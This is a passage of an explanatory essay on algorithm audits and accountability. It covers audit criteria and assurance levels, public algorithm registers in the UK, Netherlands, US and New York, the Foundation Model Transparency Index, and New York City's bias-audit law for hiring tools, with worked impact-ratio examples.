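# Algorithm audits and accountability: how far they can verify automated decisions

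## What an algorithm audit is, and what makes it verifiable

In an algorithm audit, an auditor collects evidence about a piece of software, or the organisation that runs it, compares that evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The subject is usually an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, such as a score that sorts job applicants or a check that stops a benefit payment. Software can strongly shape decisions that a person formally makes, as when a recruiter interviews only the twenty candidates at the top of a ranked list.

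Demands for such audits followed dozens of statements of AI principles, which companies, governments and professional bodies published between 2016 and 2019. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 of these documents in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). They found that the documents converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy) but differed widely over what the principles meant and how to carry them out. In the same years outsiders showed that testing was possible. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, and in 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru measured how often commercial programs misjudged the gender of faces. Lawmakers then began to write audits into bills, and in 2021 New York City made bias audits of hiring tools compulsory.

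### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means making information about a system available to someone outside the team that runs it. A city that publishes a register of its algorithms is transparent to that extent, even if nobody reads it. Accountability also needs another party. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a benefits agency, the forum might be a court or an ombudsman.

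Scholars who apply this model to software hold that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability, as *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) sets out. A forum cannot judge what it cannot see, but publishing information does not by itself oblige anyone to answer for it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) similarly argues that logs and technical files support accountability where they help someone give an account to a forum. Audits can help because the forum often cannot read the material itself. Much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* about the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor can examine the material in confidence and report a conclusion to the forum.

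### How an audit differs from its neighbours

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found that people in the field often treat auditing, impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system to provoke failures) as the same thing, and that this confusion leads to mismatched expectations.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An accuracy of 81%, for example, is the result of an evaluation. It becomes evidence in an audit once an auditor compares it with a standard and reports whether the system met that standard.

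*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes impact assessments from external audits. Organisations usually conduct impact assessments themselves to look for what might go wrong, and the output is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. An external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. A certificate is a statement that may follow an audit, and a reader needs to know which criteria it is based on.

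Investigations usually start from a suspicion and follow the evidence. Researchers often cite ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS as a model audit, but the reporters had no direct access to the system, and Lam and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for examinations with formal access. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, prefer a wider definition from Birhane and colleagues, which covers any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The wider definition seems better, because a test can have a clear criterion and repeatable steps without formal access, and even full access doesn't guarantee either.

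### The parts of an audit

Accountants worked out the structure of such an examination long before algorithm audits existed. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject that can be examined, suitable criteria for judging it, sufficient evidence of adequate quality, and a written report. The list comes from the framework that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published with *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for examining subjects other than past financial information. The three parties are the organisation responsible for the subject (the auditee), the auditor, and the people who will use the report. The auditor cannot be either of the other two.

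Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor uses to judge the subject. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results using them. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The board gives the example of customer satisfaction: one person might measure it by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and they could reach different conclusions about the same shop.

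More evidence may not make up for poor evidence. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the auditee, or when the auditor watches a control at work instead of asking about it. Auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise, so an ordinary audit offers limited protection against an auditee that fabricates its records.

An auditor can give a conclusion at two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states positively that the entity "has complied, in all material respects" with the law in question. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest non-compliance, which is not a finding of compliance. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because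 auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues have proposed their own four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for developers of the most capable models.

Materiality, a concept inherited from financial auditing, fits algorithms badly. In the IAASB's framework, an error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's intended users, whom the auditor considers as a group. This definition suits investors reading a balance sheet. But an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected is seldom among the intended users, and one wrong rejection in two thousand would hardly change a regulator's view of the tool, so the auditor could still issue a clean report.

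Lam and colleagues adapted the accountants' model to algorithms. They all work for BABL AI, a for-profit firm that has performed bias audits under New York's law since 2022, so they have practical experience and a commercial interest, which they disclose. Their "criterion audit" is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a statute. An auditor must be able to form an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from evidence obtainable during the audit, and the system must satisfy every criterion. Lam and colleagues also call for public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and publication of at least part of the results.

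The work runs in five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The auditee submits documents, from which the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching staff rerun a bias calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that states which criteria the system met, the outcome and a formal opinion.
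5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

The auditor may test the system directly or review tests that the auditee ran. Direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, while review is more efficient for large audits where the auditee has its own audit team.

### One decision, many decisions, and the organisation's controls

Lam and colleagues wrote three sets of audit criteria for New York's hiring tools, covering disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The impact criteria concern patterns across many decisions. The governance and risk criteria concern the organisation's controls, such as whether someone is accountable for bias and has carried out the duties of that role. None of the criteria covers whether the tool treated a particular applicant correctly.

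These are separate things to verify, and a system can pass on one while failing on another. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women and sends everyone above a cut-off to interview. Suppose also that the pattern passes if the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) is at least 0.8. If 300 men and 290 women get through, the ratio is 0.29 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.97, so the pattern passes. But one of the women was rejected because the software misread the dates on her CV and recorded a five-year gap that never existed. Correcting her case would only move the ratio from 0.967 to 0.970, so an auditor who looked only at the pattern would not find the error.

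Now suppose the software reads every CV correctly and applies its published rule to everyone alike. The rule deducts points for gaps in employment. Each decision follows the rule, but if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, 300 men and 180 women might get through. The ratio is then 0.6, and the pattern fails.

Controls are separate from both. The employer with the ratio of 0.6 may have a bias officer, a written charter and a finished risk assessment, and meet every criterion for controls, yet have missed the low ratio because the officer tested the tool only on the vendor's sample data, not on the employer's own applicants. Another employer may have none of these controls and a ratio of 0.97 this year, but nobody to notice if the vendor changes the model.

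The objects still affect each other. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a risk assessment finds that a hiring tool displays candidates in pages and that those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. The auditor who checks the impact ratio then has to ask whether it accounts for the page a candidate appears on.

### Five conditions of a verifiable procedure

An examination can have all the formal parts of an audit and still verify little. Jin and colleagues studied audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which US forensic laboratories use to judge whether DNA from a crime scene could have come from a suspect. Laboratories must test the software before using it in casework, and ASB 018, a 2020 standard, sets requirements for these tests. The five public reports that the researchers read could all count as compliant, but all fell short of the standard's aims.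 The laboratories mainly measured narrow aspects of the software's performance and gave less attention to the people and equipment around it. They didn't use the errors they found to set limits on the software's use, and they left out details that a third party would need to check their claims. The reports could still comply because the standard required laboratories to "address" or "consider" matters that it didn't define.

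To be verifiable and not merely compliant, an audit procedure must meet five conditions: the criterion is fixed beforehand, the evidence is tied to the system in use, another auditor could repeat the steps and get the same result, the audited organization cannot steer the auditor, and the result reaches someone able to act on it.

Auditors have to set the criterion before the test because the choice of measure can decide the verdict. Suppose an employer interviews 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, then hires 40 of the men and 36 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.75 for interviews and 0.90 for hires. With a threshold of 0.8, the employer fails on interviews but passes on hires, so anyone who can choose the measure after seeing the figures can choose the outcome. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run the test. Auditors also need to share measures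 if their results are to be comparable. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits of online platforms in the European Union, found that auditors each translate the legal duties into different metrics, so nobody can compare their conclusions across platforms.

Evidence has to come from the system in use because the system an auditor sees may differ from the one people encounter. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the system's behaviour changes because the company alters a filter threshold, a tool or the rules that route requests between models, even though the underlying model stays the same. The system may also change after the audit. The IAASB's framework limits conclusions about a process to the period the auditor examined, so they don't extend to the future.

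Someone may also have altered the evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, grades records by the strongest adversary they can withstand. The lowest grade is for an agent's own account of what it did. The next is for logs that the agent cannot change but its provider can, and the third is for records fixed by a cryptographic fingerprint that outsiders have witnessed, which exposes later tampering. The top grade is for records that a secured computing environment produces as the system runs, which also resist fabrication when they are first made. Even these can be misleading, because if the software cut off a response before recording it, an authentic record is evidence only about the part it contains.

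Repeating an audit exposes the auditor's mistakes and favouritism. The IAASB asks for documentation good enough that an experienced practitioner with no connection to the engagement could understand the procedures, the evidence and the main judgements. To rerun the work, the practitioner would also need the software version, the sample, the calculation and a margin for chance, since two auditors who draw different samples will get slightly different figures. A repeatable audit still needs a sound criterion, because a badly chosen test can give the same wrong answer every time.

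Bogen judges an auditor's independence by who controls which systems the auditor examines, which questions the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. A company that controls only the choice of systems can still shape an honest auditor's conclusion by showing only the product with the fewest problems. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee or, where the auditee pays, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The DNA laboratories also fall short on independence, since each examined software it wanted to use.

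The last condition connects the audit to Bovens's definition of accountability, which includes consequences. Jin and colleagues describe federal cases, including *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which courts excluded DNA results because the samples lay outside the range covered by the laboratory's own tests. In those cases, the judge had a specific finding to act on. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards, including ASB standards, in favour of admitting the evidence, but compliance is a much weaker basis for that decision given what the five reports left out.

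### Duties that resist a fixed criterion

The main objection to requiring a criterion fixed in advance is that some legal duties, such as treating people fairly or limiting "systemic risks" to society, set no numerical threshold. Whoever chooses one may be settling a moral or political question while presenting it as a technical one.

Measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a tool picks candidates from two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people could do the job; in group B, 250 could. The tool picks 400 capable and 100 incapable candidates from A, and 200 capable and 50 incapable ones from B. In each group, 80% of those picked are capable and 80% of the capable are picked, so the tool treats the groups equally by both measures. Yet it picks half of A and a quarter of B, an impact ratio of 0.5. It also wrongly picks 20% of the incapable candidates in A (100 of 500) but about 7% in B (50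 of 750). While the groups differ in their share of capable candidates, a tool that sometimes picks the wrong person cannot equalise both 80% figures and the rate of wrong picks. Even a tool that picked every capable candidate and no one else would have an impact ratio of 0.5. Experts disagree about which measure should count, as Lam and colleagues acknowledge, and an auditor cannot resolve that by measuring more carefully.

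Under the IAASB's framework, criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so settling for a weaker audit does not help. Overly precise and restrictive requirements, however, can reduce the audit to a checklist. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives New York's hiring law as an example of a rule apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", and an organisation may well put its effort into whatever the auditor can measure.

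The objection is a good reason to have someone with public authority choose the criterion, and to keep the auditor's conclusion within it. An auditor can verify that the impact ratio for interviews stayed above 0.8 from January to December, but an auditor who concludes from this that the tool is fair is adding a personal opinion. Where nobody has managed to define a duty precisely, as with a platform's effect on public debate, an auditor can still verify narrower facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it described and what they showed. Finding harms that nobody thought to list takes open-ended inquiry, and Bogen advises against giving that up in favor of specific tests.

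## What published registers, notices and model reports establish

Most people who want to check an automated decision system have no access to it. They depend on documents its owner publishes, such as public register entries, notices, impact assessments and model reports. The owner usually writes these itself, and often nobody independent has compared them with the system in use.

### What each kind of disclosure contains

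A public algorithm register is a list in which a government describes the systems its agencies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), and the Netherlands launched a voluntary national one in December 2022. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from around the world, including 1,507 from the Dutch register.

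The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template with two tiers: a short summary for the general public, and a fuller account of how an algorithmic tool works and its possible effects. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that departments declare the information themselves, no regulator approves it and there are no penalties for non-compliance. In New York City, Local Law 35 requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, stating each tool's purpose, the data it uses and any vendor's role.

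Registers mostly describe systems. All those that Das and Guha compared name the system and the organisation responsible, but only the US federal inventory has a field for appeals. Only the French and US registers have fields for external evaluation, and only the Dutch and US registers have fields for risks. The finding on risks depends on how researchers match fields, since Pi and colleagues report that UK entries also cover impact assessments and steps to reduce risk.

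Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment both describes and scores a planned automated system. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019), a department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the points for risk place it on one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation deducts 15% from its risk score. A system at 55%, near the bottom of level III, would then drop to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Because the department fills in the questionnaire itself, its answers about its safeguards affect which requirements it must meet.

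Companies that develop AI models publish model reports, often called model cards or system cards, which describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 model cards, which found that developers were least likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation. A notice is much shorter and goes to the people affected, as when an employer in New York City tells job applicants that software will help screen them.

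### One register entry, line by line

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies an entry in the register of an unnamed Dutch municipality. The entry covers Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a business rule engine, software that applies written rules step by step, and its rules come from welfare law. A caseworker sees the result and makes the decision.

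| What the entry gives | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check from it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's status (in use) and risk label (high) | That the municipality acknowledges using it | How many people it has assessed, and with what results |
| The legal articles behind the rules | Whether those articles are still in force | Whether the software applies them correctly |
| The datasets | Whether the law makes that kind of data relevant | Whether the data about one applicant were right |
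| The caseworker's discretion | Who is formally responsible for the decision | How often caseworkers depart from the tool's result |
| The fact that the municipality assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights | Whether it will release the assessments on request | Whether the assessments were sound and changed anything |
| Procedures for complaints and information requests | Whether the procedures work, by using them | Whether complaints lead to corrected decisions |

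If the engine still applied last year's income ceiling, it would reject people who qualify under this year's, even though every line of the register entry could be true. Finding the error would require the rules as coded or test cases with known answers.

De Troya and colleagues asked eight people, drawn from municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations, to map the system around Avola. The maps pointed to hazards that the researchers could not have identified from the register alone, including denial of benefits, declining performance and an inability to contest wrongful decisions. A study of one tool with eight participants cannot establish how common such omissions are, but it shows that a register entry can cover technology, law and procedure and still leave out how a claimant might be harmed.

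### The argument from transparency to accountability

Governments publish registers in the hope of more than an informed public. The Dutch government argues that if it shows what it does, citizens and organisations can control it better. For publication to have that effect, four things have to be true:

1. The information is complete.
2. The information is true.
3. The people who read it understand it.
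4. Someone who understands it has the power to act on it.

### Are the registers complete?

Das and Guha found that UK register entries had almost no gaps, while agencies filled in only about 55% of the available fields in the US federal inventory. But the US inventory has more fields to leave blank, since it covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information in the comparison. Both findings concern only the systems that agencies listed, so they don't show whether either register includes every system.

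The UK has improved quickly on that second kind of completeness since the ATRS became compulsory. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a May 2025 post on the government's Data in Government blog, reported that the repository held 59 records. Of these, 53 came from the previous twelve months, so the standard had produced only about six in its first two and a half years. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. By then departments had met a commitment to publish records for all the tools they had identified as of March 2025, though the commitment excluded the public bodies attached to them. Because the departments identified the tools themselves, outsiders cannot confirm that the list was complete. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector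 bodies* also allows public bodies to withhold information that could prejudice law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people to game a process.

Das and Guha looked for systems missing from national registers by comparing the registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate repository of public-sector AI in Europe. They found matches in the national register for 48 of the repository's 65 Norwegian records, but for only 6 of its 135 UK records and 9 of its 168 Dutch ones. These figures are not estimates of how much the registers miss, because the researchers accepted only clear matches and the lists differ in what they count as a system. Still, the Dutch and UK registers alone probably give a partial picture.

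A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected auditor, covered state agencies from January 2019 to November 2024 and examined four of them closely. It found that the state had no inventory of the AI it used, as GovTech reported in *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had decided that the AI policy covered it. None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed or audited its AI for accuracy and bias.

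The state published its first inventory that December. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that the inventory listed 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies. The motor vehicles department listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The State Police did not appear, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service that another agency listed. Agencies may ask to have tools withheld for safety or privacy, and the state has not disclosed how many did, so readers cannot tell whether a missing tool was withheld or overlooked. The inventory carries a disclaimer that the technology office has not "independently validated" the entries.

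In August 2026 the New York State Comptroller, who has separately audited New York City's enforcement of its hiring law, followed up a 2023 audit of AI governance in city agencies. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its Local Law 35 report in March had documented a record number of tools. That is consistent with the audit's finding, because the number of reported tools can grow while the number left out remains unknown.

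### What model developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of university researchers has published since 2023, is the best evidence on how completely the companies behind large AI models disclose information. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which the company's disclosure met a written standard. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

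Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent, and two team members scored each indicator.

The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests in its reports. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, and readers of the report cannot allow for that.

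The average in 2024 was 58, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. The comparison is limited evidence of a decline because the researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, made several standards stricter and scored a different set of companies, fewer of which submitted reports. Changes in what individual companies disclose are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores that year.

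The index has some of the features of an audit, since outsiders apply published criteria and report a result, but it measures disclosure. A company earns the point for publishing its risk evaluations whether the results are reassuring or alarming. On some indicators, it can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95 therefore measures the company's openness, not the safety or fairness of its model.

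### Are the entries true?

Readers lack the access needed to check an entry against the system itself, but they can compare it with the same agency's earlier entries. Das and colleagues linked entries in the US federal inventory that described the same system in different years and compared the answers. The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025.

One of these systems was Hurricane Score, which the Department of Homeland Security used in managing people's cases. The department said an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for someone. In 2024 it reported an established process for contesting an outcome, but in 2025 it reported that the law precluded appeals. It also dropped country of origin from the list of demographic features in 2025, and it explained neither change. The system may have changed, or one of the entries may have been wrong,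 but readers cannot tell which from the inventory. The department retired the system in July 2026.

In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about monitoring, training and appeals only for deployed systems that they classed as "high-impact". Of 272 systems matched across the two years that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the high-impact category in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of these directly to "not high-impact", which required no justification, and gave none for 18 of them. Where the rules did require a justification, the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. One part of that department classed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, while another part did not.

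Some changes may correct earlier mistakes, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which left many answers blank, later supplied most of its missing risk information, so none of this proves that agencies lied. However, federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories they reviewed, so readers have good reason not to trust an entry without checking it.

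### Who understands the entries, and who can act on them?

The best-known philosophical objections to the argument come from Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argue that seeing a system's parts is different from understanding how it behaves, especially when its behaviour depends on the people and institutions around it. They also argue that disclosure may change nothing if nobody has the power to compel a response.

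Evidence from registers supports the first objection. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was supposed to inform. Other researchers have found registers either too thin to be useful or too technical for citizens. Australian government agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but many of these are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The UK's Government Digital Service reports in *Working in the open* that in March 2026 it evaluated how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is an odd measure of a register's success, since a register that exposed a bad system ought to lower it.

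Improving the text of a disclosure does less to answer the objection about power. A person who finds a worrying entry in the UK repository can write to the department, but the standard assigns no regulator to approve or reject what the department declared. New York City had no formal process for public concerns about its AI when the Comptroller followed up. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to create one, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond six budgeted positions.

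China requires companies that offer algorithmic services to the public to register them, and a company that fails to meet the requirements may be unable to launch its service. Pi and colleagues show that the regulator receives detailed security assessments while the public sees only basic information. British registration is more transparent to the public but has no comparable consequences for companies.

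### Disclosure as preparation for an audit

Defenders of registers can still argue that disclosure makes later audits possible, because an auditor cannot examine a system that nobody outside the agency knows about. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists thinks oversight bodies and researchers need New York's inventory before they can ask informed questions. A published entry also commits the agency to a dated statement that others can test. Zou could compare the state's list with contract records only because the list existed, and Das and colleagues found the contradictions over Hurricane Score by reading public files.

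Registers may also be useful before any outsider reads them. De Troya and colleagues cite research on Dutch organisations that found a "disciplinary effect", in which having to fill in an entry led staff to take stock of their algorithms and identify the risks. On this view, the most important readers are auditors, ombudsmen and journalists, who can interpret an entry on behalf of the people the algorithm affects and have some means of pressing for an answer.

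This reply seems right, but it supports a more modest claim than the one governments make for registers. It also holds only if auditors can match entries to the same system over time. This is difficult with the US files, which have no identifiers that carry over from year to year. Das and colleagues had to match systems by title and description and review uncertain pairs by hand. They recommend permanent identifiers, a visible history of changes and a stated reason whenever an agency reclassifies a system. Canada will soon face the same problem, because its second federal AI register, due by the end of 2026, will replace the first from 2025.

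## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has, within the past year, compared how often the tool favours men and women and people of different races. The employer must also publish the figures. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and no government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Because the compulsory part of the audit is a short calculation, the law's record is good evidence of how much a calculation can verify by itself.

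### Which employers need an audit

The law binds employers and employment agencies, not the vendors that build the tools. It applies to jobs at an office in the city, to remote jobs attached to such an office, and to agencies located there. It covers only tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. It applies to screening as well as the final choice, so a program that sorts CVs at the first stage can need an audit even if a manager later interviews the candidates. A program that searches a database for people to invite to apply does not need one, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

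The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in its 2023 rules to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement.

Two employers that use the same CV-scoring program can therefore have different duties. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each and the test 20%. It needs no audit unless it lets the score overrule the interviewer, even though it gives the score the same weight as the first employer does.

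### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9.

Many tools only give scores, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median. The auditor then compares these rates to get the impact ratio.

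The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, that makes 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one example in the rules, 41 of about 2,600 applicants (1.6%) are Native American or Alaska Native, so an auditor could omit their ratio. The auditor would have to justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, from which a reader could work out the ratio.

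A bias audit should normally use data from real use of the tool. An auditor may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The pooled records don't have to come from similar jobs. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data, but it forbids auditors to use software to infer an applicant's race or sex.

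Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group. The summary must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the hiring law does not require the employer to offer one.

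### The absence of a pass mark

An employer can comply with the law by publishing its ratios, however low they are. DCWP's guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One of the specimen audits in the rules is for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". These are four of its 14 combined categories:

| Group | Applicants | Share scoring above the median | Impact ratio |
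|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 12 | 58.3% | 0.78 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The department presents this as an example of a properly conducted audit, and the hiring law would not stop the employer from continuing to use the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

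Readers of these audits often use 0.8 as an unofficial pass mark. The figure comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on employee selection, under which federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disadvantage to a group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

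A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. In a small group the gap may be due to chance, and federal law lets an employer defend a procedure with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Discrimination is also possible when the ratio is above 0.8. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but 900 more women would have gone forward at the men's rate. Rejecting even one applicant because of her sex is discrimination, whatever the ratio.

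Without an official pass mark, some auditors and vendors have announced their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor who wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

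### What the ratios measure

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to collect every bias audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each for one tool and one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

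This result is compatible with an earlier study that seems to contradict it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the ratios in the reports it collected were above 0.8; Gerchick and colleagues give the share as 96% of 386 ratios. The results differ because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and they fall at random, about 60% of audits with 23 ratios each will contain at least one low ratio. An employer or a critic can therefore cite whichever result better supports their case.

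The scoring rate has a more serious weakness, because employers seldom use the median as their cut-off. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 80 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's. The published ratio would be correct under the rules but would not show this disparity. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities at every point in the range of scores, so that readers can check the cut-offs employers actually use.

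The law also treats each tool separately, while an applicant may have to get past several. If women pass a CV screen at 85% of the men's rate, and those who remain pass a video assessment at the same relative rate, each tool has a ratio of 0.85, but the ratio over both stages is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Recruiters' decisions can widen or narrow the gap, and the required calculation leaves them out unless the records include them. The calculation also leaves out disability, age and pregnancy.

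Auditors applied the formula differently even though the rules specify it. The formula compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so the ratio cannot be above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that was. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these ratios to different views about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, some auditors may have ruled out a very small group with a high selection rate as the comparison group. That may be statistically sensible, but it means two auditors could publish different ratios from the same records.

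### Missing, pooled and invented data

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The ban on inferring race or sex avoids one source of error but leaves auditors no permitted way to fill in the missing data.

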